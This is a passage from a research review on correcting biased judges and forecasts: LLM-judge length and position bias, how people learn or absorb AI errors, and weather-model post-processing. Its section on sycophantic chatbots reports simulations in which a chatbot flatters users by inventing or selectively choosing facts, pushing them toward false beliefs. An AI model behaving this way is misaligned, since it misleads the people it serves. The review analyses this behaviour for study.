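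The best-known application to AI judges is Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports how often the chatbot wins. This score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

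The regression has a term for the chatbot, one for the difference in length, and one for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

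AlpacaEval's regression can estimate the effect of length because it fits one quality term per chatbot to hundreds of answers of different lengths. If a chatbot wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. This is wrong if the chatbot's longer answers are also better, which they may well be. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* finds that length influences verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, and readers may have good reason to want more information.

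Dubois and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail badly. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that compared well with the baseline. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Swapping the order

Position is easier to correct because the user controls it. Let D be everything in the equation except κ. The log-odds for A are D + κ when A comes first and D − κ when A comes second, so their average is D. The user needs no ground truth to remove κ, because only the order of the answers changes.

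Zheng and colleagues suggested declaring a winner only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise calling a tie. Putting the answers in random order takes half as many judge calls and averages out the bias over many pairs, but doesn't remove it from any single verdict. With typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders. This removes position bias by construction, and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

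Swapping does nothing about length or formatting. D still contains c(x_A − x_B), because a long answer is just as long in second place.

### Why comparisons cannot separate length from quality

A user who wants to rank individual answers needs a separate quality for each one, and each answer has only one length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons then contain no information about how much of an answer's success comes from its length. The proof takes one line. Choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c:

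(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) + κ = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

The terms with δ cancel for every pair, so the predicted verdicts are the same. Only the sum θ + cx, the answer's apparent quality, affects the comparisons.

An invented example shows how this affects a ranking of four answers, two elaborated (x = 1) and two plain (x = 0).

| Answer | Elaborated? | Quality if c = 2 | Quality if c = 0 |
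|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 2 | 2 |
| B | yes | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | yes | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A is the best answer if the judge strongly prefers elaboration, but only third, behind B and D, if the judge has no such preference. The predicted choices are the same in both columns for every pair; for example, the judge should prefer B to A 82% of the time. Asking the judge again, or adding more answers of the same kind, therefore cannot show which column is correct.

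Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts from four open models. They fixed c at different values, refitted all the other parameters each time, and checked how well the equation explained the verdicts. In all 48 sets of answers, the fit was the same for every value of c, to four decimal places. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra comparisons added no information about c. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in measurement have long known about this kind of problem. They are concerned that people who correct AI judges report the result as though they had estimated it from the data.

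Software will still return a value for c, because the usual method includes a prior that mildly favors small parameters. Among the combinations that fit equally well, the prior selects one that attributes almost all of the length-related difference in apparent quality to bias. In the example, apparent quality averages 3 for the elaborated answers and 1 for the plain ones, so the method sets c close to 2 and ranks A first. This amounts to assuming that long answers are no better than short ones on average. The judge's comparisons cannot show whether this is true of the answers being judged.

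### When the correction helps and when it does harm

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues built answers for which the assumption was true. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made from six statements, some true and some false, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half the answers, chosen independently of quality, they added an authoritative-sounding clause with no content to every statement. Each set had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. The researchers had the judge compare every pair in both orders and measured recall, the share of the five best answers that ranked in the top five.

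| Judge | Sets of answers | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

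For the five weaker judges at the top, recall rose by 0.20 to 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant on their own, since three or five sets are too few for the test used. Swapping the order and taking a majority vote left average recall for these five judges at 0.61, the same as with no correction. A simpler method, which subtracts the part of each answer's score that length predicts, did as well as the full model.

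Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five of the best answers without the correction, so it could not improve their results. The evidence that they are unbiased is limited, because none judged more than three sets, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plain answers, did worse after correction. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79, because the model had to estimate a coefficient that should have been zero.

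The correction does more harm where length is a sign of quality. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people scored for quality, longer summaries tend to have higher scores. Correcting for length reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, recall of the best two answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 may itself have favoured detail.

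In further simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between length and true quality grew. It became a loss at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many answers there were. A user therefore can't apply a fixed cutoff, and would need ground truth to know the correlation anyway.

### Two ways to supply the missing information

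One remedy is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions share one quality, which cancels when the judge compares them:

log-odds(judge prefers long to short) = c(x_long − x_short) + κ

A user can separate κ from c by showing the judge each pair in both orders, because only the order changes.

The 48 sets of answers described above contained each content in both versions. The verdicts provided no information about c when the equation gave every version its own quality, but they did when Xu and colleagues gave the two versions of each content a single shared quality. More data then helped, because the comparisons included both versions of each content. With eight contents, the best value of c made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value within one unit of it (a difference of 10.8 in log-likelihood). With 40 contents, the difference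 was 172.7.

A deployer can often produce such pairs by asking the chatbot to write each answer twice, but the two versions must be equally good. If the longer one explains something that readers need, the method will count a real merit as bias. The estimate also applies only to the kind of lengthening tested. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers but penalised obvious filler, so a single coefficient for word count would describe its preferences poorly.

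The other remedy is to check the correction against a few trusted verdicts, from people or from a much stronger judge. The user applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted verdicts 100 times for each set. With only five trusted verdicts, the rule allowed a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

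The rule also often rejected useful corrections, approving them 34% of the time with ten trusted verdicts and 59% with 40. With 40 verdicts, recall was 0.76 for judges whose preference for length was a real fault, compared with 0.85 if they had always been corrected. Forty verdicts from a stronger judge cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one set. The user can spread this cost over many sets of the same kind, but needs new verdicts if the task changes enough that length might become a sign of quality.

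Users can also fit the correction to trusted verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which some of the worse answers are deliberately attractive, Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to estimate how far to discount length and formatting. In one group of misleading pairs, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the model's preference for length matched people's, agreement slipped only from 94% to 93%.

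### A bias that starts in the prompt

The few worked examples that users often put in a judge's prompt can make the judge more lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted.

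| Examples that accept the answer | NExT-QA (people accepted 56.5%) | MSVD-QA (people accepted 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set of examples | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set of examples | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 and 19.5 points higher than people's. Three rejecting examples did not make it noticeably stricter. The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so accepting examples reinforced that tendency while rejecting ones had to overcome it. They did not measure this directly. The study covers one small judge and one accept-heavy set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. More extreme rejecting sets might still lower the acceptance rate.

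A deployer could correct the inflated rate afterwards with human labels, but would need new labels whenever the examples changed. Balancing the examples requires no labels. Similarly, if layout isn't part of what the user wants to judge, they can remove the markdown from both answers beforehand instead of estimating its effect.

Balancing the examples did not make the judge reliable on individual answers. On NExT-QA, it disagreed with people on 73 of the 200 answers with the accept-heavy examples, and on 82 and 69 with the two balanced sets. The balanced sets gave nearly the right acceptance rate because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancelled out. These errors would no longer cancel out if the share of right answers changed, so the user would still need a correction such as Rogan–Gladen.

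## Whether people learn an AI's biases by using it

Most people who use an AI system never fit a statistical correction to its outputs, but they may still notice that it underestimates costs or agrees with them too readily, and allow for this when they read its answers. To do this well, they need to find out how often its outputs were right and weight each output by how much it adds to what they already know.

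### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are unusually well placed to learn a model's errors because they use the same few models every day and soon see what the weather did. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) measured how much American forecasters improved on the models they consulted. The forecasters drew rainfall maps by hand after comparing several models with recent observations. The main measure of success was the threat score, which is the area where they correctly predicted at least an inch of rain in 24 hours, divided by the total area where they predicted that much, that much fell, or both.

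Over two decades, the forecasters' one-day threat scores were 20 to 40% higher than those of two American models. The score of one of these, the Global Forecast System, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and at that pace the model would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters. The forecasters scored 5 to 15% higher than the European Centre's model.

Part of the forecasters' lead came from correcting a bias. All three models predicted an inch of rain over too small an area, while the forecasters got the size about right. But when the researchers removed this bias from the forecasts, the forecasters still scored significantly higher than the European model and the Global Forecast System, so they must also have placed the rain better. Fresher information gave them some advantage, since they issued their maps three to seven hours after the models' forecasts arrived.

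However, an automated product that combined many models and adjusted for their biases did equally well, and it came out an hour before the forecasters' maps. In 2012, its scores for predicting an inch of rain did not differ significantly from theirs, either one or three days ahead. The results for maximum temperature were similar. The forecasters improved on MOS, particularly when they changed its forecast by at least 8 °F (4.4 °C), but even with daily feedback they did not beat the best bias-corrected ensemble.

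Human forecasters were more accurate than neural networks in a more recent comparison. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) compares official US forecasts of tropical cyclones' maximum winds, 24 hours ahead, with forecasts from an ensemble of neural networks whose inputs included the forecasters' written discussions. Over 1,078 forecasts for 64 storms, the average error was 7.69 knots for the official forecasts and 8.97 knots for the networks. But the forecasters could consult many other models, so the gap does not measure how much their own judgement added.

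Experts may also adjust a model's forecast because they are predicting a different quantity. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports that for years the Australian Bureau of Meteorology did not define its hourly wind forecast precisely. The automated forecast gave a middle estimate of the wind on the hour. Meteorologists edited it towards the strongest sustained wind during the hour, which was more useful for warnings. The Bureau then defined two separate forecasts and used a linear regression to convert one into the other. In a test on spring 2019, the regression predicted the strongest sustained wind better than the meteorologists' edited forecasts at every lead time. The Bureau now shows its forecasters daily scores and uses such comparisons to decide which forecasts to automate.

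### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to test which kinds of AI errors people learn to expect. They recruited 25 players for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Objects came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or sound. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that computed the right label, but this earned nothing, so accepting a label was worthwhile on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin erred.

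In the simplest version, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about one recognisable group, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, but still accepted its labels for small blue ones. The player later learned to override those too, but realised that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake. Most of this player's wrong decisions came before round 45. Players earned less when Marvin was wrong about two groups, such as red squares and small circles. They generally also earned less when the objects had more visible features.

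Players could learn an error pattern that held only most of the time, as long as Marvin made no errors outside it. When Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85% of the objects in one group and none of the others, more players made the best choice as the game went on. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of that group and 15% of the other objects, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

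This last version most resembles a real AI system, which makes some errors everywhere. A simple tally would still have worked, because 20 objects of each kind are nearly always enough to tell an 85% error rate from a 15% one. But players had less reason to learn. Accepting a label outside the bad group earned 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, but only 1 cent on average when it was wrong 15% of the time, so a player who always pressed the button lost little. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is.

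People who know when an AI fails can sometimes prevent the failure instead of correcting the output afterward. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers had planted a fault in the AI, such as making it stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this used their own units to draw enemies out of that quarter. The paper suggests that people may achieve more with a simple, consistent AI than with a more capable one whose failures are hard to predict. Knowing an AI's pattern of errors helps only until an update changes that pattern.

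### Doctors who see an AI's prediction

Unlike players in the assembly-line game, who had no opinion of their own about the objects, doctors have to combine their own opinion with the AI's. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and state the probability of each abnormality. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw predictions that an AI had made from the X-ray alone. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced specialists as the ground truth.

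The AI ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. A radiologist who correctly combined the predictions with their own judgment would not become less accurate, on average, after seeing them.

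To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used data from 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They fitted this equation:

log-odds(probability reported with AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log-odds(probability reported without AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition and how likely it would be if not. A radiologist who combined the information correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The equation also fitted best assuming they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

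Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a condition. A shadow on one patient's X-ray leads the radiologist to put the probability at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's figure reflects only the same shadow, it adds no information, and the right answer is still 40%. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by nearly four, so a radiologist who counted the AI's figure as entirely new evidence would report 72%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would report 50%. The low weight on the AI limits the error from counting the shadow twice, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make their judgement worse in cases like this.

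A regression can avoid both mistakes. The researchers used one to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided probability and the AI's probability. It had an AUROC of 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. This method is much like MOS, with a person's judgement as one of the predictors. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because they measured it on the same cases they used to fit the regression. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, without such a correction, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

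The experiment doesn't show how well radiologists would use an AI after years of practice. About 60% had worked with AI tools before, but their introduction to this one was a briefing and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI. But practice may help radiologists less than it helps forecasters, because radiologists often never find out for certain whether they were right.

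### Repeating an AI's bias after it is gone

Users may also adopt an AI's bias instead of correcting it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were one shade, which was dark for half the participants and light for the others. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was wrong about every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right about all the others. These errors were visible in the images, and participants without the AI rarely misjudged them.

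In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the recommendations misclassified about 2.2 of the ten biased samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Two online experiments, with 199 and 197 people, then tested the effect of switching the AI on or off partway through. The table shows the share of biased samples that people misclassified.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
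| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, although in Experiment 2 their error rate fell by about half. They also extended the bias to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In Experiment 3, they classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its errors once they started using it. Noticing that the AI made mistakes, which 81% of the participants in Experiment 3 said they had done, did not protect them either.

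A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether warnings help. The researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The AI was actually wrong 17% of the time.

| What students were told | Errors on biased samples, with AI | Errors on biased samples, afterwards | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
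|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Students who received no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but copied its errors most often. Users cannot tell from an overall error rate which recommendations to reject. The evidence that the warning helped is limited, because the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the phase with the AI.

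A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, gave clearer support. A general warning about bias and mistakes in AI systems roughly halved the errors people made on biased samples after the AI was gone. It did not significantly change how people classified the ambiguous samples. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without the AI throughout. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than that group.

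These were short tasks with students and online volunteers, so the results may not apply to doctors who know their field and bear the consequences of mistakes. The online volunteers in the 2026 study received a flat fee, while players in the assembly-line game lost money whenever they accepted a wrong label. But the effect also appears in other tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) finds that people become more biased after repeated use of biased AI systems, including a widely used image generator.

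### A chatbot that agrees with the user

Flattery is harder to allow for than a fixed bias, because its direction depends on what the user has just said. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated its effect on a user who reasons perfectly. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In the simulation the claim is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

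1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
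4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user was at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point.

A naive user believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. The user reaches 99% confidence in it once the reports supporting it outnumber the others by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this happened in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. It happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of conversations at π = 1, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user voiced early on. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the naive user less often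 at every π above zero.

A chatbot that never invents anything can still mislead users by choosing which true facts to report. When a user voices the falsehood, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports it 64% of the time, so a constant flatterer reports a misleading fact that often. When the user voices the truth, the flatterer reports a misleading fact only if both facts support the falsehood, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user therefore gets misleading facts 40% of the time, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But once a user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the facts they hear support it. An undecided user reaches that point after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones.

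### A user who knows about flattery

An informed user knows how the chatbot flatters but not how often (π). The user first treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the claim together from the conversation. The chatbot misled informed users far less often than naive ones. Probability theory explains why. If a user starts undecided, understands how the chatbot works and updates correctly, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π the user considered possible.

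When the chatbot could invent facts, informed users were misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot if π, the rate of flattery, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Many of the chatbot's reports are honest at these levels, so the user is right to keep learning from it. But the user can't tell which reports are flattery, and a run of flattering ones sometimes reinforces a mistaken opinion. Users were misled less often from π = 0.6 upwards, because the chatbot agreed so regularly that they noticed and stopped relying on it.

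Informed users found it harder to discount a chatbot restricted to true facts. The rate at which it misled them kept rising with π and was higher than the rate for chatbots that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves fainter statistical traces. They did not test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic supports it. When a user is undecided, an impartial chatbot's reports support the user's stated opinion 50% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters supports it 100% of the time if it can invent facts, but only 74% of the time if it is restricted to the truth, because sometimes neither fact supports what the user said. A user therefore needs a longer conversation to detect the truthful chatbot's flattery, and may form a firm belief in the meantime.

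In the model, a user can also remove the feedback by tossing a coin each round to decide which opinion to voice, a remedy similar to swapping the order of two answers. A truthful flatterer then reports misleading facts 40% of the time whatever the user believes, as an impartial chatbot would. With real chatbots, a user could ask the same question several times while professing opposite views. This would show which parts of the answer depend on the professed opinion, though it would not correct invented facts.

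The simulation shows that flattery can mislead even a perfect reasoner, so a user who falls for it was not necessarily careless. It does not show how often this happens to real people. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities arbitrarily, though they report that other values gave the same general pattern. They cite an estimate that leading models flatter 50 to 70% of the time, but a rate measured on test questions may not correspond to π in a long conversation. Real users can also consult other sources, which the simulated user cannot. But the simulated user knows exactly how reliable the facts are and what a flatterer is trying to achieve, while a real user may not know the motives behind an AI's reports.

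Real users may also recognise flattery and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues review studies in which some people became more sceptical when they noticed flattery, while others accepted or even welcomed it. Chat transcripts show that Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of flattery, but his delusion continued.

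## How weather services keep corrections working when the model changes

Regressions and people both learn to correct for a particular model's errors, and those corrections can be wrong once the model changes. Suppose a weather model's temperatures are 2 °C too high and the MOS equation subtracts 2 °C. If the modellers remove the error, the equation still subtracts 2 °C, so the corrected forecasts become 2 °C too low. If the new model's temperatures are instead 1 °C too low, the corrected forecasts become 3 °C too low. In both cases, the corrected forecasts get worse even though the raw forecasts have improved.

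An old equation can also give too little weight to a better model's forecasts. In the earlier example of clear and overcast nights, MOS gave cloud a coefficient of 4 instead of 8, because the cloud forecast was wrong a quarter of the time. If a new model always got the cloud right, the old equation would be 2 °C too warm on clear nights and 2 °C too cold on overcast ones. The mean squared error due to cloud would still fall, from 12 to 4, but a refitted equation would reduce it to zero.

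Even a small upgrade can spoil a correction. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* tests this on a simplified simulation of the atmosphere. The first forecast model had 20% too much friction between two layers of air, and an upgrade halved that error. The correction fitted to the first model "completely fails" on the second. If halving the friction error also halves the bias, the old correction subtracts twice as much as it should, leaving a bias as large as the upgraded model's uncorrected one but in the opposite direction.

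### The American upgrade of 2001

In May 2000, the US weather service introduced new MOS equations for its global model. *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes an upgrade to the model that was prepared a year later. The upgrade changed how the model handled clouds and how it placed hurricanes at the start of a forecast, partly to reduce false alarms about tropical storms. From March 2001, the modellers ran the new version alongside the old one (a "parallel run") and gave the new version's forecasts to the MOS developers.

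The developers put these forecasts into their existing equations. For March, the resulting forecasts of daily highs and lows were about 2 °F (1.1 °C) colder than those from the old model at most lead times, and less accurate. Forecasts of cloud cover and the chance of rain were no worse. After hearing about the cold shift, the modellers found that an error in the new version's calculation of snow albedo (the share of sunlight that snow reflects) was contributing to it.

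They fixed it in April and re-ran the new model for February to test it on a winter month. The February temperature forecasts were slightly more accurate than the old model's, but the bias had changed from about 1 °F too warm to 0.5 °F too cold. In Alaska the forecasts were 1.5 °F too cold, and forecasts more than five days ahead were less accurate. A third test, from mid-April to mid-May, also found a cold bias and some loss of accuracy.

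The service adopted the new model on 16 May anyway. The model had removed the false hurricane alarms and improved forecasts of tropical winds, and the service judged that these gains outweighed the cold bias. People who used only the temperature forecasts had to deal with the bias, though the upgrade mainly helped others.

### Long mixed records and a one-day stopgap

The developers had fitted their equations to forecasts from many versions of the model, going back to 1992. After the upgrade, they tested whether a more uniform record would have been better by fitting two new sets of equations for the warm season. One set used forecasts from 1997 to 2000, and the other used only 1999 and 2000, when the model had changed little. They tried all three sets on the new model's forecasts for mid-April to mid-May 2001, at about 330 sites. The existing equations did best, the 1997–2000 equations were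 a close second, and the 1999–2000 equations did worst.

One possible reason is that a regression fitted to a record from one model version corrects for errors specific to that version, which the next may not share. But the shortest record also had the fewest cases and the least variety of weather. The test covered one month and can't separate these explanations.

Erickson and colleagues also tried a stopgap that estimates the new model's bias from a single day:

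corrected forecast = forecast − (yesterday's forecast for today − today's analysis)

If yesterday's forecast for this morning was 12 °C and the analysis (the estimate of current conditions) gives 14 °C, the stopgap adds 2 °C to today's forecasts at every lead time. The developers applied this correction to the model's temperatures at four levels of the atmosphere, then refitted the MOS equations using the adjusted temperatures.

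Subtracting yesterday's forecast error from today's forecast relies on three assumptions: the bias appears within a day, stays roughly constant at longer lead times, and is larger than the random error. The last assumption matters because yesterday's error is partly random. If the random errors of the two forecasts are independent and each has variance σ², the corrected forecast has a mean squared error of 2σ², compared with bias² + σ² without correction. The correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than σ.

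In the spring test, the stopgap reduced the cold bias in daily highs by about 1.5 °F at all but the shortest lead time. At most lead times, the forecasts were nearly as accurate as those from the old model and equations, even though the stopgap left out one of the best predictors, the model's temperature near the ground. The archive lacked the values needed to adjust that predictor. The stopgap helped less at long lead times, but it kept working well through August.

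### Updateable MOS in Canada

Canada's weather service had already abandoned MOS once, as Wilson and Casati recount in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*. It introduced MOS in 1986 and by 1989 had replaced it with perfect prog, which needs no archive of model forecasts. The models were changing too often, and adding a second one had doubled the work. One set of perfect prog wind equations, tuned to the 1989 model, stayed in use until 2000, though the model changed several times. Wilson and Casati say its quality "surely must have decreased", but no forecaster complained, so users may not notice that a correction has become less accurate unless someone measures it.

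Laurence Wilson and his colleague Marcel Vallée then designed updateable MOS, which has run since September 2000. It fits ordinary MOS regressions, but from running totals instead of the individual past forecasts and observations. With one predictor x and an observation y, the slope is

b = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / (nΣx² − (Σx)²)

With one predictor, the regression needs only the number of cases and four sums, and the system adds each new day's data to these totals. More predictors require more sums of the same kind. The system keeps separate totals for each version of the model and combines them as a weighted sum. Working from these totals makes it practical to refit the equations about once a week for more than 700 places.

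Data from a new model version get no weight until there are at least 30 cases, or 35 for rain. After that, each new case can count up to 1.6 times as much as an ordinary one, and the old cases get whatever weight brings the weighted total to 300. The old data drop out as the number of new cases approaches 300, or slightly more for wind and rain. Wilson and Vallée chose 300 because earlier work suggested that stable equations need about that many cases.

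For example, 50 new cases with a weight of 1.6 count as 80, so the old cases must count as 220 to bring the total to 300. If there are 440 old cases, each gets a weight of 0.5. Suppose the old model was 2 °C too warm and the new one has no bias. The equation then subtracts about 1.5 °C, compared with 1.8 °C if every case counted equally. Either way, it overcorrects until enough new data arrive.

The system's first model change came on 11 September 2001, when Canada replaced the part of its regional model that simulates the land surface. A six-week parallel run had supplied about 35 cases, so the equations already included data from the new version on the day of the switch. Over the next three weeks, at about 220 stations, the raw temperature forecasts were too cold and the corrected ones slightly too warm. The designers expected some overcorrection because most of the data still came from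 the old version, which had larger daily swings in its bias. Updateable MOS still explained two to three percentage points more of the variation in temperature than perfect prog did. For the chance of rain, it outperformed perfect prog only for about the first 18 hours of the forecast.

Vallée and Wilson, in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*, measured how much the new data helped forecasts the following winter, from January to early April 2002. They compared the blended equations with equations fitted only to the old model. The old equations overcorrected the temperature bias more than the blended ones did. For cloud cover in four categories, the blended equations were right 43.8% of the time nine hours ahead, compared with 41.0% for the old ones. At 42 hours, the figures were 38.0% and 37.7%.

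These gains are modest, and old equations can remain useful after a real upgrade. Wilson and Casati show a comparison in which temperature forecasts from old equations were still much more accurate than the new model's raw output, although adding new data improved them further.

Their later results show that updateable MOS reduced the typical temperature error by about 0.5 °C in 2013, roughly the same as a decade earlier, which suggests that better models had not made this correction unnecessary. In 2018, Canada stopped correcting its cloud and rain forecasts this way and used smoothed model output instead, mainly because it was easier to maintain, but it kept the temperature and wind corrections. Stauffer, Vergeiner and Mayr adapted the design to the European Centre's model in *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)*.

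### Rolling windows and Kalman filters

A simpler approach is to fit the correction only to recent forecasts, as Australia does with its 30-day window. A month after an upgrade, the old model no longer affects the correction. But a month may contain no heavy rain or fog, which leaves no data for correcting forecasts of these rare events. For this reason, the American developers, who were testing a 30-day regression for temperature forecasts in 2001, expected the approach to be hard to use for rain, low cloud and precipitation type.

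A Kalman filter instead updates the correction after every observation. It treats the regression coefficients as quantities that drift over time. In the simplest case, the only coefficient is the bias:

new bias estimate = old estimate + k × (latest error − old estimate)

The gain k lies between 0 and 1. The filter calculates it from two variances:

k = P / (P + r)

Here P is the uncertainty in the current bias estimate, and r is the variance of the random error in a single day's forecast. Each day the filter adds a small amount to P, because the bias may have drifted, then reduces P after processing the new error. The user chooses how much to add. A larger amount makes the filter discount old data faster, but also makes the bias estimate more sensitive to random error.

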